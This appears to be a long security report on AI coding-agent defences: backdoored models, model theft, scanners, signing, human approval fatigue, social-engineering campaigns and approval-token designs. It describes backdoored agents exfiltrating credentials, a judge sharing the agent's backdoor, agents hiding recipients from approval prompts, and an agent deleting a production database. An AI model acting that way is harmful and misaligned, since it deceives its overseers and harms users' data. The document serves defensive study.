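Some attackers try to steal weights instead of changing them. A thief can run the model without the provider's safeguards, search for bits to flip, practise attacks in private and train a convincing backdoored imitation. Theft from a hosted provider happens on the provider's systems and doesn't change how the customer's agent behaves, so a client-side proxy has nothing to inspect. The provider has to prevent the theft by limiting who can reach the files and how much data can leave its servers.

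### One backdoored agent, three outcomes

Suppose a developer downloads a fine-tuned coding model and runs it with a well-configured proxy. The agent works well for weeks, until a trigger appears, such as a change of year or a certain keyword in a project file. How much the proxy helps then depends on what the attacker trained the model to do.

If the model makes a forbidden call, such as uploading the developer's login keys to an unknown server, the proxy has a good chance of blocking it, because the evidence is in the call. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor against their own backdoor. A small classifier screened each call in about four milliseconds and sent the most suspicious ones to a language model, which also read the conversation. Together, the two models caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless ones.

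Every malicious call in that test used the same command, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the monitor would handle other attacks. The deletion command from *Kerkoporta*, `rm -rf *`, would be harder to judge. It removes everything in the current folder, and a rule that exempts deletions inside the project would allow it.

A backdoored model can misuse a call that the developer permits, such as a search of online documentation. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored model that reads what the agent has stored about the session and sends it out in a request that looks like an ordinary search. The model can make a genuine search at the same time, which helps hide the other request.

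A proxy with a strict list of approved sites could stop this if the attacker's site isn't on the list. A proxy that judges only the content of the request may let it through. Pallakonda and colleagues cite Zhang and Pei (2026), who used disguised searches of this kind and found that two existing filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, didn't stop them.

**Faulty code or advice.** The developer asks for a login page, and the model writes one with a subtle security flaw, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did when the prompt contained the trigger year. The agent saves the code with a normal edit inside the project, which Claude Code's auto mode allows without running its classifier. The developer might also ask which library to use, and the model recommends one that the attacker controls. That answer is plain text, so the proxy receives no tool call.

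Broader security designs can have the same gap. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes seven layers of technical controls for agents but leaves out poisoned weights and the safety of text that people read. For this kind of harm, developers have to rely on the checks they would use on any code or advice of uncertain quality, such as review, security testing and consulting a second source.

In all three cases, the proxy can limit the effects of the backdoor but can't find or repair the cause. If it blocks the upload, the model will attempt it again the next time the trigger appears, perhaps on a colleague's machine that has no proxy. The log may not help much in identifying the cause, because a prompt injection could produce an identical call. A developer who blames the last web page the agent read might block that page and keep using the corrupted model.

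### When the judge has the same backdoor

The proxy also needs a sound judge to block the forbidden call. In Son's experimental operating system, the same loaded model runs the agent and judges its calls. For each call, the system compares how strongly the model favours the answers "Safe" and "Dangerous".

An attacker who controlled that model's training could teach it to include a particular string, such as an unusual folder name, in its malicious calls and to answer "Safe" whenever a call contained that string. The judge would then approve the agent's malicious calls, and only the fixed rules could still stop them. On their own, those rules missed most of the dangerous calls in Son's tests.

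A separately trained judge from another source avoids this problem. Two models from the same provider may not be separate enough, because both could have been trained on the same poisoned data. Limiting the judge's input also helps. The classifier in auto mode doesn't receive tool output, so a keyword in a project file couldn't trigger a backdoor in the classifier unless the agent repeated the keyword in a call.

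### Why no test can guarantee a clean model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that testing a model for backdoors before installing it can't work against every attacker, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their definition compares an honest model, *M*, with a backdoored one, *M\**. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *T* is almost equally likely to accept either model:

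|Pr[*T* accepts *M*] − Pr[*T* accepts *M\**]| ≤ ε(*n*)

Here *n* measures the length of the attacker's secret key, and ε(*n*) shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. An efficient test finishes in a reasonable time even for long keys, which rules out trying every possible key.

The first proof works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and uses digital signatures. The attacker keeps a private key for making signatures and builds the matching public key, which can only check them, into the model. The backdoored model behaves as follows:

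1. It checks whether certain parts of the input form a valid signature.
2. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants.
3. If they don't, it gives the same answer as the honest model.

A tester who can only try inputs and look at the answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes that nobody can forge one efficiently, and much of internet security relies on the same assumption. But someone who could examine the model's inner workings might find the signature check.

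The second proof covers the case where testers can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain simple models, whose training begins with random numbers. The attacker picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. For one kind of model, finding that pattern would require solving a problem closely related to the ones that some modern encryption relies on.

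These results don't show that any language model in use has such a backdoor, or that an attacker could hide one in a large language model from someone with full access to its weights. They also apply only to an attacker who builds or trains the model, not to one who only plants documents on the web.

An undetectable backdoor can still have visible effects, such as a tool call that the proxy can block. It may also be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by retraining the model or altering its inputs. But the first proof shows that a model from an untrusted supplier could pass every practical test of its behaviour and still have a backdoor.

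### What current scanners find

Real attackers may not use such careful constructions, and the backdoors that researchers have built by ordinary fine-tuning do leave traces. Pallakonda and colleagues tried three ways to find theirs before anyone used the model:

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling unusual outputs | The model's weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | At the most random setting, backdoored models made the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, and clean models never did |
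| Measuring how far the weights have moved | The original model and a clean model trained in the same way | The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times as big in the backdoored models |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained in the same way | No reliable difference |

The first method raises the model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often and sometimes produce the hidden call without the trigger. It is the most practical of the three, but the team already knew which command to look for. They suggest that a general classifier of dangerous calls could remove the need to know the command, though they haven't tested this on other attacks.

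The second method needs a clean model trained with the same recipe and data, minus the poison. An outsider would rarely know the recipe and data, and a dishonest publisher could lie about the recipe. Benchmarks failed because they measure average behaviour and almost never include the trigger.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, could detect sleeper agents. These probes require access to the model's internals.

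A model's written reasoning can reveal a backdoor. Syros and colleagues trained their models to mention the trigger in their reasoning before acting on it. When they left this step out, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from between 84% and 95% to 1% or less. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught the attack. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so it would miss this evidence.

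Future attacks may not leave this clue. Syros and colleagues cite more recent work in which a poisoned model gave the attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looked completely harmless.

A scanner can also miss a backdoor if it tests the model in the wrong setting. In another experiment, Syros and colleagues made the backdoor depend on a tool that Claude Code offers. With the tool present, the attack succeeded in 63% of trials for the smaller model and 95% for the larger one. It never succeeded when they removed the tool or ran the models in a different harness, Pi. A website that tests uploaded models in its own harness might therefore pass a model that is dangerous in Claude Code.

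Syros and colleagues conclude that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded model has no backdoor. Scanning is still worthwhile because it can catch careless attackers and force others to work harder, but a clean result is only modest evidence that the model is safe.

### What a signed model proves

Model signing aims only to confirm that the user has the files the publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Before loading the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signed list. This catches a replaced file, as long as the user got the publisher's public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. The list should cover the template, the settings and any adapter as well as the weights.

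A signature on a model's weights, like one on software, doesn't protect against a malicious publisher. It doesn't protect against poisoned training data either, because an honest publisher would unknowingly sign the poisoned model. And it can't detect bits that flip in memory after the software has checked the file.

A developer's signature on a model doesn't cover quantized versions, because their weights differ from the original ones. Whoever made the quantized version can sign it, but users then have to decide whether they trust that person. Where possible, it is safer to get a quantized version from the original developer or to make one from the signed original.

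### What users of hosted models cannot check

An operator who uses a hosted model never receives its weights, so the operator can't scan them or compare their hashes with a signed list. The provider protects the model file, which removes some risks on the operator's own machine, but the operator has to trust the provider about which model is running and how it was made. The only direct evidence is usually a field in each response that names the model.

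The model name in a response can differ from the one the operator requested. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, asked several language models to judge 1,119 possible agent actions, mainly to find out whether different checks miss the same harmful ones. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of these actions, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 50 of those batches. In 36 of the 50, only the field that named the model showed the change.

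The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in one of Yang's three collections, but only 32% in another. Twelve of the 50 batches followed a refusal by the model, which suggests that some of the version changes were automatic fallbacks, but Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. The results show that a model can change in the middle of a job without the operator noticing, but they aren't evidence of an attack.

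Such a change can matter a great deal when a proxy uses the model to judge calls. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 harmful actions. In two sets of results that Yang's records attribute to the older Sonnet 4.6, the model missed 21 and 38. The way Yang collected the answers also affected the results, but most of the gap seems to come from the version. After a version change, an operator could be relying on a miss rate that no longer applies.

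Part of the problem is that operators often request a model by a general name, which doesn't identify a version. General names let the provider upgrade the model without the customer changing any settings. When Yang requested `deepseek-chat`, a model called `deepseek-v4-flash` answered all 1,638 requests. In a separate run, Yang requested specific versions of three Claude models and got the right one every time.

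Operators can request a specific model version where the provider offers one, record the model name returned with each call, and regularly repeat a fixed set of test tasks. A sudden change in the test results would be a reason to investigate. But the provider supplies the model name, and the operator cannot check it independently. If an attacker altered the weights on the provider's servers, the responses could still carry the same name.

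## How often operators catch a dangerous request

An operator who can't verify which model is running can still refuse its requests. Many harnesses and proxies leave the decision to the operator when their own checks give no clear answer. But the proxy also follows the operator's instructions, and the operator can be deceived. Suppose an email persuades a developer that the company's backups now go to a new address, which belongs to an attacker. The developer asks the agent to upload the customer database there, and clicks "approve" when the proxy holds the upload for approval. The proxy has worked as designed, and it has the developer's genuine permission to let the upload through.

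Attackers can try to influence the operator's answer to a single approval prompt, the standing rules that determine when prompts appear, or what the operator does outside the session. A proxy can at least record a bad approval. If the rules are too loose, the prompt may never appear, and a command the operator types in another window doesn't pass through the proxy.

### One dangerous command in a long session

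Anthropic published the largest test of single approvals in August 2026 to explain why auto mode, its automatic check on Claude Code's actions, was becoming the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

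The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

Testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

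With a sample this large, chance would probably shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is whether paid testers behave like developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed the test environment was safe. But they also knew they were being watched, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline over time may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, if the people who clicked fastest saw the most prompts.

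Anthropic was also testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace. The study used one kind of mistake, an obviously dangerous command that appeared without warning. Auto mode missed 11% of these commands, but 17% of the real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other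 ways. For example, people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in an earlier article. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The controlled study is more informative because the researchers knew the command was dangerous and could count how often people missed it.

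Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, a much higher rate than for individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise some requests more than others, which seems right, but the comparison has little to do with security. A developer can reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or misunderstands the feature. Individual commands rarely give a developer design reasons to object, so even an attentive one would reject fewer of them.

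The plan figure does show that people will read a request and object to it when they have an opinion about its subject. A plan is written in ordinary language and appears at a natural pause before work starts, whereas a prompt to approve a command interrupts work already under way, and approving is the quickest way to resume it.

### Rules that loosen and stay loose

Many operators deal with constant prompts by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command-line action.

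Others write permanent rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had done so. For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Interpreter rules are almost as permissive even though they name only one program, because a Python script can delete files or send data across the network as easily as the shell can. Nearly everyone who had written a rule had therefore allowed practically anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

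In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) describe the same drift across the industry. They found that in the 21 agent products they examined, each "always allow" click widens what the agent may do, and nothing in the products later narrows it. They cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database. They attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

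An attacker gains more from a loose rule than from a distracted operator, because the rule removes the need to deceive anyone. If an operator allowed all Python commands in March to get through a tedious task, that approval also covers whatever a prompt injection makes the agent run in Python in September. A proxy with separate rules might still stop the command, unless the same operator has loosened those too.

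Auto mode deals with part of this problem by ignoring the broadest rules while it is on, but the rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic also admits that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

### When the agent deceives the operator

Anthropic's testers could see the evidence in the text of the command. An operator may also have to judge an agent's finished work with no sign of what went wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice that an attacker has compromised the agent they are working with.

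The team built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with nine tasks, and recruited 303 people, who each did three. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate with help from an agent, but one CV contained hidden text instructing the agent to praise the applicant. In another, they compared taxi fares, and a planted instruction in one company's tool made the agent add $10 to a competitor's price. In a third, the agent recommended a malicious software package with a name similar to a real one's.

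Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual. "Unsure" counted as noticing. Those who had noticed something then described it, which showed whether they understood the attack. The team also compared three kinds of warning:

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
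| Persistent reminder | An icon and short warning with every reply | 20.0% |
| Interactive alert | A dialog that stopped work after suspicious output until the participant acknowledged it | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack when they had just the static disclaimer. Across all three groups, 14.1% noticed something.

The paper presents these percentages as shares of people, but they fit a count of tasks better. It also reports that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, perceived an attack, which makes sense if each person had three chances to notice one. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact effect of each warning is uncertain. Still, by any of these measures, most participants missed the attacks.

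The interactive alert helped most when people could check the result easily. In one task, a hidden instruction made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. The share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. For the taxi fares, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, probably because checking a price meant looking it up somewhere else.

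Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the stronger warnings, because they took the warnings as evidence of a careful system. One IT professional reported that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A proxy that regularly displays its warnings could have the same effect on its users.

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced IT or coding experience noticed less than other participants. With the static disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for the others. None of the experts noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the code or advice and assume the agent produced it honestly.

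That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The gap between 6.8% and 9.6% is small enough to be chance, although it was in the same direction for all three warnings. The experts were general IT and coding professionals, so the result doesn't show how security specialists would do. It's safer to conclude that technical skill didn't protect people than that it harmed them.

HAT-Lab's 8.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% measure different things, although they look similar. Anthropic's testers had to answer yes or no to a visible command. HAT-Lab's participants had to notice, without being asked during the task, that something was wrong with work that looked normal. Some of the planted text was invisible, so a participant could have read the whole CV without finding it. More attention would have helped Anthropic's testers, but many of HAT-Lab's participants lacked the information they needed.

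### Fake recruiters

Some attackers avoid the agent's prompts and persuade developers to run malicious code themselves. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026) describes a campaign, active since at least December 2022, in which attackers pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency or AI companies. They hold technical discussions, follow up politely and eventually set a coding exercise that requires the candidate to download and run a project.

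In a more recent version, the candidate opens the project in Visual Studio Code, which asks whether to trust the project's author. If the candidate agrees, the editor automatically runs a task from the project that installs malware, giving the attackers remote access. Other victims reach a fake interview site that shows a made-up technical error and a command to paste in to fix it.

The trust prompt works properly in these attacks, showing a reasonable question before the code runs. But the candidate has spent days talking to the supposed employer, wants the job and can't easily do the exercise without opening the project. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft found projects with three separate triggers for the same malicious code, so a candidate who avoided one might still set off another.

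The malware searches for cloud credentials, signing keys, password stores and cryptocurrency wallets. Some of these may give access to the systems of the victim's current employer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m*, Japanese, American, Australian and German agencies attribute the campaign to a North Korean group and count at least 30,000 infected devices in more than 100 countries between about December 2025 and July 2026.

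The attackers can also reach people who never spoke to a recruiter. In September 2026, the Rust programming language's security team warned that attackers were offering jobs and collaborations to the maintainers of popular Rust libraries. Help Net Security's *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* (2026) reports that the same kind of attack briefly compromised one library, arrayref, in August. It isn't clear whether the same group was responsible.

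Most of the published cases involve code editors, but the approach also works on coding agents. Datadog Security Labs describes a recruiter asking a candidate to open a take-home exercise in an agent. Even if the malicious code runs only when the agent installs and runs the project, not at start-up, the proxy receives only a call that developers make every day.

The operator may not even see a trust prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* covers a separate campaign that the security firm Proofpoint found in April and May 2026. The attackers sent more than 250 emails to developers at almost 100 organisations, with links to projects that ran code when someone opened the folder. Visual Studio Code showed a trust prompt first, but the Cursor editor ran the code without one.

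### Fake installers and commands to paste

An attacker can also reach the operator before the agent is installed. Under Anthropic's official instructions, users install Claude Code by copying a command from a web page and running it in a terminal. Push Security's *InstallFix* describes attackers who cloned that page almost perfectly, changed the command and bought search advertisements that placed their copy above the real one. The altered command installed malware that steals saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

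Most scams of this type must give the victim a reason to run a command, such as a fake error. Here the victim was already looking for a command to run, and the real instructions look much the same. Clicking elsewhere on the fake page led to the genuine site, so some victims could have noticed nothing wrong.

Push Security sells protection against such pages, but other firms report the same problem. Expel's *InstallFix* attributes 13% of the malware incidents the company observed in March 2026 to fake installation pages. Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* reports that the security firm Sophos counted 38 malicious incidents involving AI among its customers in the year to June 2026. Thirty involved fake software, and Claude was the most common brand, appearing in 26. Expel's and Sophos's figures cover only their own customers, so they don't show how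 common the attacks are elsewhere.

ClickFix is the wider family of attacks in which a web page persuades someone to run a command by hand. Microsoft's *TerminalFix campaign deploys reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (2026) describes a version that uses a fake "prove you are human" check on compromised websites. According to SC Media's report on Microsoft's figures for 2025, ClickFix accounted for 47% of initial break-ins and phishing for 35%.

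Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) explains that involving a person helps a ClickFix attack slip past automated security. A client-side proxy doesn't cover the operator's own terminal, because that terminal isn't one of the agent's tools. If a hijacked agent can't get a command past the proxy, it could ask the operator to paste the command into a terminal. The request would be ordinary text in a reply, and many operators would expect an agent to give that kind of help.

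Attackers already exploit people's trust in AI tools in a similar way. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* describes campaigns against Mac users that moved from fake download sites to shared conversations that the attackers had prepared on the real ChatGPT site.

### Which remedies are likely to help

The obvious response to approval fatigue is to ask people for approval less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that software should filter out the clear cases and leave people the decisions that need judgement. Auto mode, for example, blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, so a harness that sent every blocked call to a person would raise about four false alarms per 1,000 harmless calls.

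Showing operators fewer prompts won't be enough. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts, so removing fatigue might only bring operators back to that rate. Rare prompts may get more attention than frequent ones, but the study didn't test that. HAT-Lab's results suggest that a prompt also needs to stop the work and ask about something the operator can check quickly. "Delete the live customer database?" is easier to judge than a long command that happens to contain the database's address.

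Reviewing a plan makes better use of people's attention. An operator who reads that the agent will change the production database can object before it starts. Plan review is good at catching misunderstandings about the task, but it is much weaker against an attacker because the plan is only the model's description of what it will do. A prompt injection can arrive after the operator approves the plan, and a backdoored model could write a harmless plan and then do something else.

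Li and colleagues favour training in which people experience a simulated attack and then learn what they missed. In the groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of participants who noticed an attack said straight after the experiment that they would be more cautious in future, but nobody checked whether their behaviour changed. Participants who had previously had problems with AI noticed more attacks (9.5% compared with 5.0%), which gives the idea some support, but they still missed most of them.

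An organisation could run its own version of Anthropic's test by occasionally asking staff to approve a fake dangerous command that does nothing when approved. This would train staff and measure how many dangerous commands they catch in their normal work. Staff might learn to recognise the fake commands, so these would have to vary.

Neither Anthropic nor Li and colleagues tested a second approver. If two people each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch only about 25%, and possibly less if each relaxed because the other was also checking. A second person is more useful if they aren't absorbed in the task and can confirm the facts separately. In the fake backup address example, a colleague who phoned the infrastructure team would discover the deception, but one who only read the same email might not.

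A second approval also takes time, so it suits rare actions with serious consequences, such as deleting production data or sending customer records to a new destination. Changes to the proxy's own rules should also need a second approval. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the second approver by first deceiving one person into adding a permanent exception.

None of this helps much against a fake recruiter. Microsoft recommends that companies review any project a recruiter supplies before staff run it, but people looking for a new job are unlikely to ask their current employer to check a coding exercise. Its other main suggestion, to do such exercises on an isolated, disposable machine without work credentials, is more realistic. The Rust team advises maintainers to set up video calls themselves instead of accepting a stranger's link. To avoid a fake installer, people can go directly to the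 developer's known site instead of following an advertisement.

### Why people should still decide the serious cases

Wang and colleagues argue against taking people out of the decision altogether, even though Anthropic's numbers might seem to justify it. One reason is that the operator has information the model lacks. A request to "fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may restart a server, and the answer may depend on whether a customer is using it that afternoon. Even a better model can't work this out if nobody has told it. They also point out that an attacker may be able to manipulate a model that judges actions, just as an attacker can manipulate the agent.

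Their appeal to industry practice is less convincing now. They found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 products asked for approval during use and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. Auto mode, which does much of this checking, became a default only four months later. Companies may have relied on people because the automatic alternatives weren't yet good enough.

The argument about missing information still holds, because auto mode's most common mistake was misjudging whether the operator had agreed to an action, and the operator is the best person to judge that. Anthropic also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, although its study suggests that few people keep this up for long.

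A sensible design would have the classifier handle routine calls and the operator review a few actions that are hard to undo. The operator should be able to refuse an action that the classifier has allowed, but one person's approval shouldn't be enough to override a block on the most dangerous actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Otherwise, an attacker who couldn't fool the classifier would only have to fool the operator, who may be the easier target.

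## Making an approval match the action that runs

Even an operator who reads every prompt carefully can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out part of it. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their boss. A prompt injection makes the agent add a blind copy to an attacker's address and omit the copy from its description in the approval prompt. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, gave this approval request to 15 language models acting as automatic approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw a list of the actual recipients.

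An accurate prompt can also go out of date. After the operator clicks "approve", an argument may change, another agent may reuse the approval, or the same command may do something different because the files it uses have changed. A proxy is well placed to prevent some of these mismatches because it receives the real tool call as well as the agent's description of it.

### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property consent integrity. The idea comes from digital signatures, where "what you see is what you sign" is an old requirement. A hardware wallet for cryptocurrency, for example, shows the payment details on its own screen, so malware on the computer can't alter them. Weng's version for agents has four conditions:

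1. A trusted program outside the agent writes the description, and bases it on the action itself instead of the agent's account.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, which credentials the action will read and what it will permanently delete.
3. The agent can't write on, cover up or answer the approval prompt.
4. Only the approved action can run under that approval.

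No system can fully meet the second condition. A payment's amount and recipient are easy to display, but an agent's action may be a command that starts a compiled program. No analyser can always determine what a program will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker guarantee, relative to a particular analyser. The system must show every security-relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract, and must mark as uninspectable or high-risk any action the analyser can't classify. The other three conditions stay the same.

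An approval system should prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs after an approval prompt that showed neither the danger nor a warning that the analyser couldn't explain the action. A system could avoid all such bypasses by marking every action as uninspectable, but its prompts would be useless. A fair test therefore has to measure both missed dangers and unnecessary warnings.

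Weng did this with a prototype analyser of about 500 lines of code. The dangerous commands came from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. Of 1,330 commands, the analyser identified a danger in 405, marked 792 as uninspectable and silently passed 133, or 10.0%. Many of these were fairly mild. For example, 85 only wrote to temporary folders, and eight did something harmless, such as creating a folder.

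The unnecessary warnings were a bigger problem. On 28,798 examples of normal commands, the analyser marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools. An operator who got that many warnings would soon stop reading them. A longer list would reduce the warnings but could also cause more silent passes, since every silent pass in the other test involved a tool on the list. Weng concludes that an analyser that examines actions only at this boundary can't avoid this trade-off.

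### Binding an approval to one action

The fourth condition is easier to meet, because software can compare two actions without understanding either. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a kind of proxy that runs on a separate machine from the agent. When a tool call needs approval, the gateway takes these steps:

1. It rewrites the call in a canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same text. For example, it writes file paths out in full and puts email addresses in lower case. It refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't include.
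2. It computes a hash of the canonical form and stores both.
3. It builds an approval card from the canonical form, lists every recipient at the top and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. The user reads the card on a phone and approves it with a passkey, a private key on the phone that signs the hash.
5. When the agent asks to run the action, the gateway checks that the approval is still valid and unused. It refuses if the agent now presents different arguments, and otherwise runs its own stored copy of the call.

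Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, proposes a similar credential called an approval token, which covers seven fields:

token = H*ₖ*(person, agent, session, tool, hash of arguments, scope, expiry)

H*ₖ* is a hash that requires a secret key, *k*, so only a program with the key can issue or check a token. The scope is the range of calls the approval covers, such as one exact command or any command that begins with `npm run test`.

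Suppose an operator approves a $200 payment to a supplier, and the amount changes to $2,000 before the payment runs. An attack or a bug could cause this.

| Field | At approval | At execution | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Dana | Dana | Yes |
| Agent | Main agent | Main agent | Yes |
| Session | 41 | 41 | Yes |
| Tool | `send_payment` | `send_payment` | Yes |
| Arguments | Acme Ltd, $200 | Acme Ltd, $2,000 | **No** |
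| Scope | This payment only | This payment only | Yes |
| Expiry | 14:10 | 14:10 (the time is 14:04) | Yes |

Changing the amount changes the hash of the arguments, and therefore the token. The proxy finds no approval for the $2,000 payment and blocks it, without needing to detect whether the amount is suspicious. To go ahead, the agent needs a new approval, and this time the card will show $2,000. A credential should also work only once, as in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, or the original $200 payment could run twice.

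Other designs adapt this sequence. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) requires separate authorisation for each protected field of an action, then grants a single-use permission to run it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the sequence to agent-operated browsers, where a web page can change between the approval and the click. Its card describes the action the browser is about to take, and the default answer is "no".

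Many existing tools lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited open-source agent software and could determine for eight approval mechanisms whether an action could change after approval. Three mechanisms, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, kept the approved action fixed, and one did so partly. The other four allowed it to change. The audit did not include Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

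In the team's scripted attacks, approvals that didn't name a specific action never stopped changed arguments, reused approvals or permissions extended to a new recipient. The gateway stopped all of these attacks.

### How much a truthful card helps

Binding an approval to an action doesn't help if the approver agreed to the wrong action. To test the card, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. In each one, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. A simulated approver let 54% of the attacks succeed when it saw only the agent's description. With the gateway's card, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the gateway allowed without requiring approval.

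That approver was a program that compared the card with the task perfectly, so a person would probably do worse. The team also simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared. For this approver, the card was no better than the agent's description alone, and 54% of attacks succeeded. When the team removed the explanation from the card, only 5% did.

On a broader set of requests, the 15 language models caught 30% of attacks when they had only the agent's description and 98% when they had the card. However, they also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card, and none with only the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages. Excluding those refusals, the rate was about 2%.

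Removing the agent's explanation made no significant difference to the models. The study included no human approvers, so it can't show whether people would ignore a misleading explanation as easily. Leaving the explanation out, or hiding it until the approver asks, seems safer.

### The same command with a different effect

Wang tested how often Claude Code went beyond an approval without asking again when no attacker was involved. Wang then replayed the recorded tool calls through a program that checked approval tokens.

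| What went beyond the approval | Without token | With token |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 runs | 0 of 19 |
| A session used an approval from an earlier session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An approved test command read a file that the approval didn't mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| An approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

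The first two results depend on Wang's own rule that an approval doesn't extend to subagents or later sessions unless the settings allow it. Many people who click "always allow" presumably expect the permission to last beyond that day. Wang also simulated the earlier session instead of recording a real one. In six further live runs, the token check blocked every attempt to reuse an approval, but none of the agents finished its task afterward.

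The token did little in the last two tests because none of the fields had changed. In the commit test, the operator had approved the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of changes to the project's history. A Git hook in the project first added every other changed file, so the approved command also saved one that the operator hadn't meant to save. The token stopped only one run, in which the agent had added a second command.

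Any approval tied only to the text of a call has this limit, and so does a card built from that text. One solution is to tie the approval to the action's effects. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls the problem stale consent. For example, someone might join a mailing list after the operator approves an email to it but before the agent sends the email. The paper's system, EffectGuard, does a dry run, asks for approval of the specific effects, and checks them again immediately before the real run.

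In a test with 1,377 actions proposed by language models, approvals tied to the call let through an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard let through none and blocked no harmless actions. The researchers designed the test environments to study changing data, so 7.8% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work.

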